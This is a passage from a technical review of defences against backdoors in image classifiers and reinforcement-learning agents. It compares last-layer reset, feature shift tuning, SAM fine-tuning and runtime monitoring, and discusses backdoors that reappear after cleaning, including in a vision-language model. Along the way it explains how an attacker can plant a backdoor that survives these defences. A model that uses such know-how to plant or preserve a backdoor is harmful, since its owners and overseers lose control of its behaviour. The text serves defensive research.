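| None | 87.8% | 82.1% | 95.4% |
| Last layer reset, then training | 43.9% | 67.0% | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 22.1% | 22.7% | 58.5% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The reset alone worked well only on Tiny-ImageNet, where the researchers used a different kind of network that was pretrained on other images. On the other two datasets, the backdoor often survived even though the new last layer was trained without any poisoned images.

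Min and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier layers represent the trigger. When attackers poison 10% or more of the images, triggered images form a separate group inside the network, and retraining the last layer is usually enough to remove the backdoor. At 5% or less, triggered images overlap inside the network with genuine images of the attacker's chosen class, so a new last layer that learns to recognise the genuine images will also assign the triggered ones to that class.

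The same could happen after a last-layer reset in an agent. Suppose the lander's trigger produces nearly the same internal signals as a state just above the ground, where firing the main engine is correct. A new last layer trained only on clean landings would learn to fire the engine in response to those signals, so the backdoor could still work even with no poisoned experience in the replay buffer.

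Feature shift tuning addresses this by forcing the new last layer to differ from the old one. If $w$ holds the new layer's weights, $w^{\text{old}}$ the old ones and $\theta$ the rest of the network, it minimises

$$L(\theta,w)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{old}}\rangle,\qquad \lVert w\rVert=\lVert w^{\text{old}}\rVert.$$

Because the length of $w$ is fixed, training can reduce the second term only by turning $w$ away from its old direction. The earlier layers then have to change too so that the network still classifies clean images correctly. This lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 but by more than five on Tiny-ImageNet. A control policy might lose more performance, because small errors in its actions can add up over an episode.

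### Fine-tuning with SAM on clean data

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports much better results for SAM than the table above. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training images reduced average success across the ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5% with SAM and to 38.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

Ordinary fine-tuning does little because the network already classifies clean images well, so its gradients are tiny. SAM gives training a larger gradient to work with. The version in this paper also moves large weights further:

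$$\epsilon_i=\rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $w_i$. If a backdoor weight of 4 and an ordinary weight of 0.2 have the same gradient, SAM's first step moves the backdoor weight 400 times as far. Neurons involved in a backdoor often have large weights, so this disturbs them most.

But the formula also multiplies by the gradient, so on clean states SAM would not change the lander's trigger weight. Fine-tuning with SAM on clean data can weaken a backdoor only if the backdoor shares enough of the network with the ordinary task for clean data to affect it.

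Min and colleagues may have gotten weaker results because they used a simplified version of the method, tested attacks that poisoned 5% of the images or less, and fine-tuned with only 2% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On Tiny-ImageNet, one attack still succeeded 98% of the time after fine-tuning with SAM.

### Why SAM can both strengthen and erase a backdoor

SAM's effect on a backdoor depends on whether the training data is poisoned, which explains the seemingly conflicting results. When a batch contains poisoned states, taking the target action lowers part of the loss, so SAM can help the backdoor form. Clean batches don't reward the target action in response to the trigger, and SAM's larger weight changes can damage the connections that link the two.

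It also matters who trains the network and when:

| Training data | Who uses SAM | Attack success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Owner, during initial training | 60.2%, against 59.5% without SAM | Simulated robots |
| Poisoned | Attacker, on a finished agent | 32.6%, against 17.8% without SAM | Simulated robots |
| Clean | Defender, after an attack planted without SAM | 2.5%, down from 95.7% | Image classifiers |
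| Clean | Defender, after an attack planted with SAM | 99.99% in one test | Image classifiers |

The last row comes from Pham and colleagues' experiment. An attacker who plants a backdoor with SAM may therefore get both a higher success rate and protection against a defender who later uses SAM.

A defender also has to be sure that the new experience is clean. Fine-tuning with SAM against a SCAB opponent or in a Daze simulator could strengthen the backdoor. Fine-tuning on triggered states with genuine rewards, as in SHINE, should weaken it, because the loss on those states favours the correct action. SAM might then speed up the removal, but no one has tested this.

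None of these experiments uses SAM to fine-tune a backdoored agent on clean experience, either. The results could differ from those for image classifiers because a PPO agent has no correct labels to learn from. Once the agent has mastered its task, its advantages average close to zero, and the direction of SAM's first step may depend mostly on random variation between episodes.

### Backdoors that return after removal

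A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone from the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that defences had apparently cleaned and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 1% as many as were used to plant the backdoor.

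Attack success quickly rose again after every practical defence tested, including fine-tuning with SAM. It recovered to about 82% on average after a pruning method and 85% after feature shift tuning. A network that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the images that restored it in the cleaned networks, so the cleaned networks must have kept something that made relearning easy.

Min and colleagues attribute this to how little the defences change the network. They examined the straight line between the backdoored and cleaned weights and found that the cleaned networks had not moved far enough along it, so a little poisoned training could push them back. Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which moves the network further from those weights.

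One treatment, fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that contained the real trigger, kept attack success low after the new poisoning even without this remedy. BIRD, PolicyCleanse and SHINE try to do something similar with recovered triggers. They might therefore remove backdoors more durably than resets or SAM on clean data alone, provided the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one. None of the three papers reports a test in which poisoning resumes after the defence.

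Other work supports the finding that cleaned networks remain vulnerable. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reactivated backdoors in cleaned classifiers by altering the input, though it was less successful on those cleaned by feature shift tuning. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned samples restored high attack success in a model with 7 billion weights after fine-pruning or another pruning defence. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the directions in weight space that the attack had changed.

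An agent that keeps learning could be especially exposed, because even a little poisoned experience from the original source might undo the cleaning.

### Guarding the agent while it runs

Some owners can't retrain an agent because they have no access to its weights or can't recover the trigger. They can still monitor the agent and intervene when it seems to be responding to a trigger.

*Plan2Cleanse* uses a simulator to search for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent fail. While the agent runs, the method checks for similar moves. When it finds them, it tests alternative actions in the simulator and carries out the best one. The backdoored humanoid's win rate with the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from better planning in general. Each replacement action takes about 2,000 simulated steps, and the simulator has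 to be reasonably accurate.

*BehaviorGuard* compares the agent's action probabilities with a record of normal behaviour instead of looking for triggers. After five unusual steps in a row, it starts replacing about half of the actions with ones from the record. Against the attack that kept rewards within their natural range, it scored 1.09 on Yu and colleagues' measure of restored performance, compared with 0.72 for SHINE.

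In single-agent tasks, however, BehaviorGuard chooses the replacement by time step and ignores the current state. That may work in a game that unfolds similarly each time, but it could be dangerous for a lander in changing wind. BehaviorGuard also waits for five unusual steps before it intervenes, so it misses a trigger that causes a single disastrous action.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) monitored the agent's neurons instead of its actions. They trained simple classifiers on neuron activity from clean episodes in a grid world where the agent must avoid lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which looks like a normal part of the scene. The best classifiers flagged up to 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

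Such an alarm can trigger a handover to a person or a simpler backup program. This works better for a car, which can pull over, than for a drone in flight. The backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who copies the agent without its monitor gets a working backdoor.
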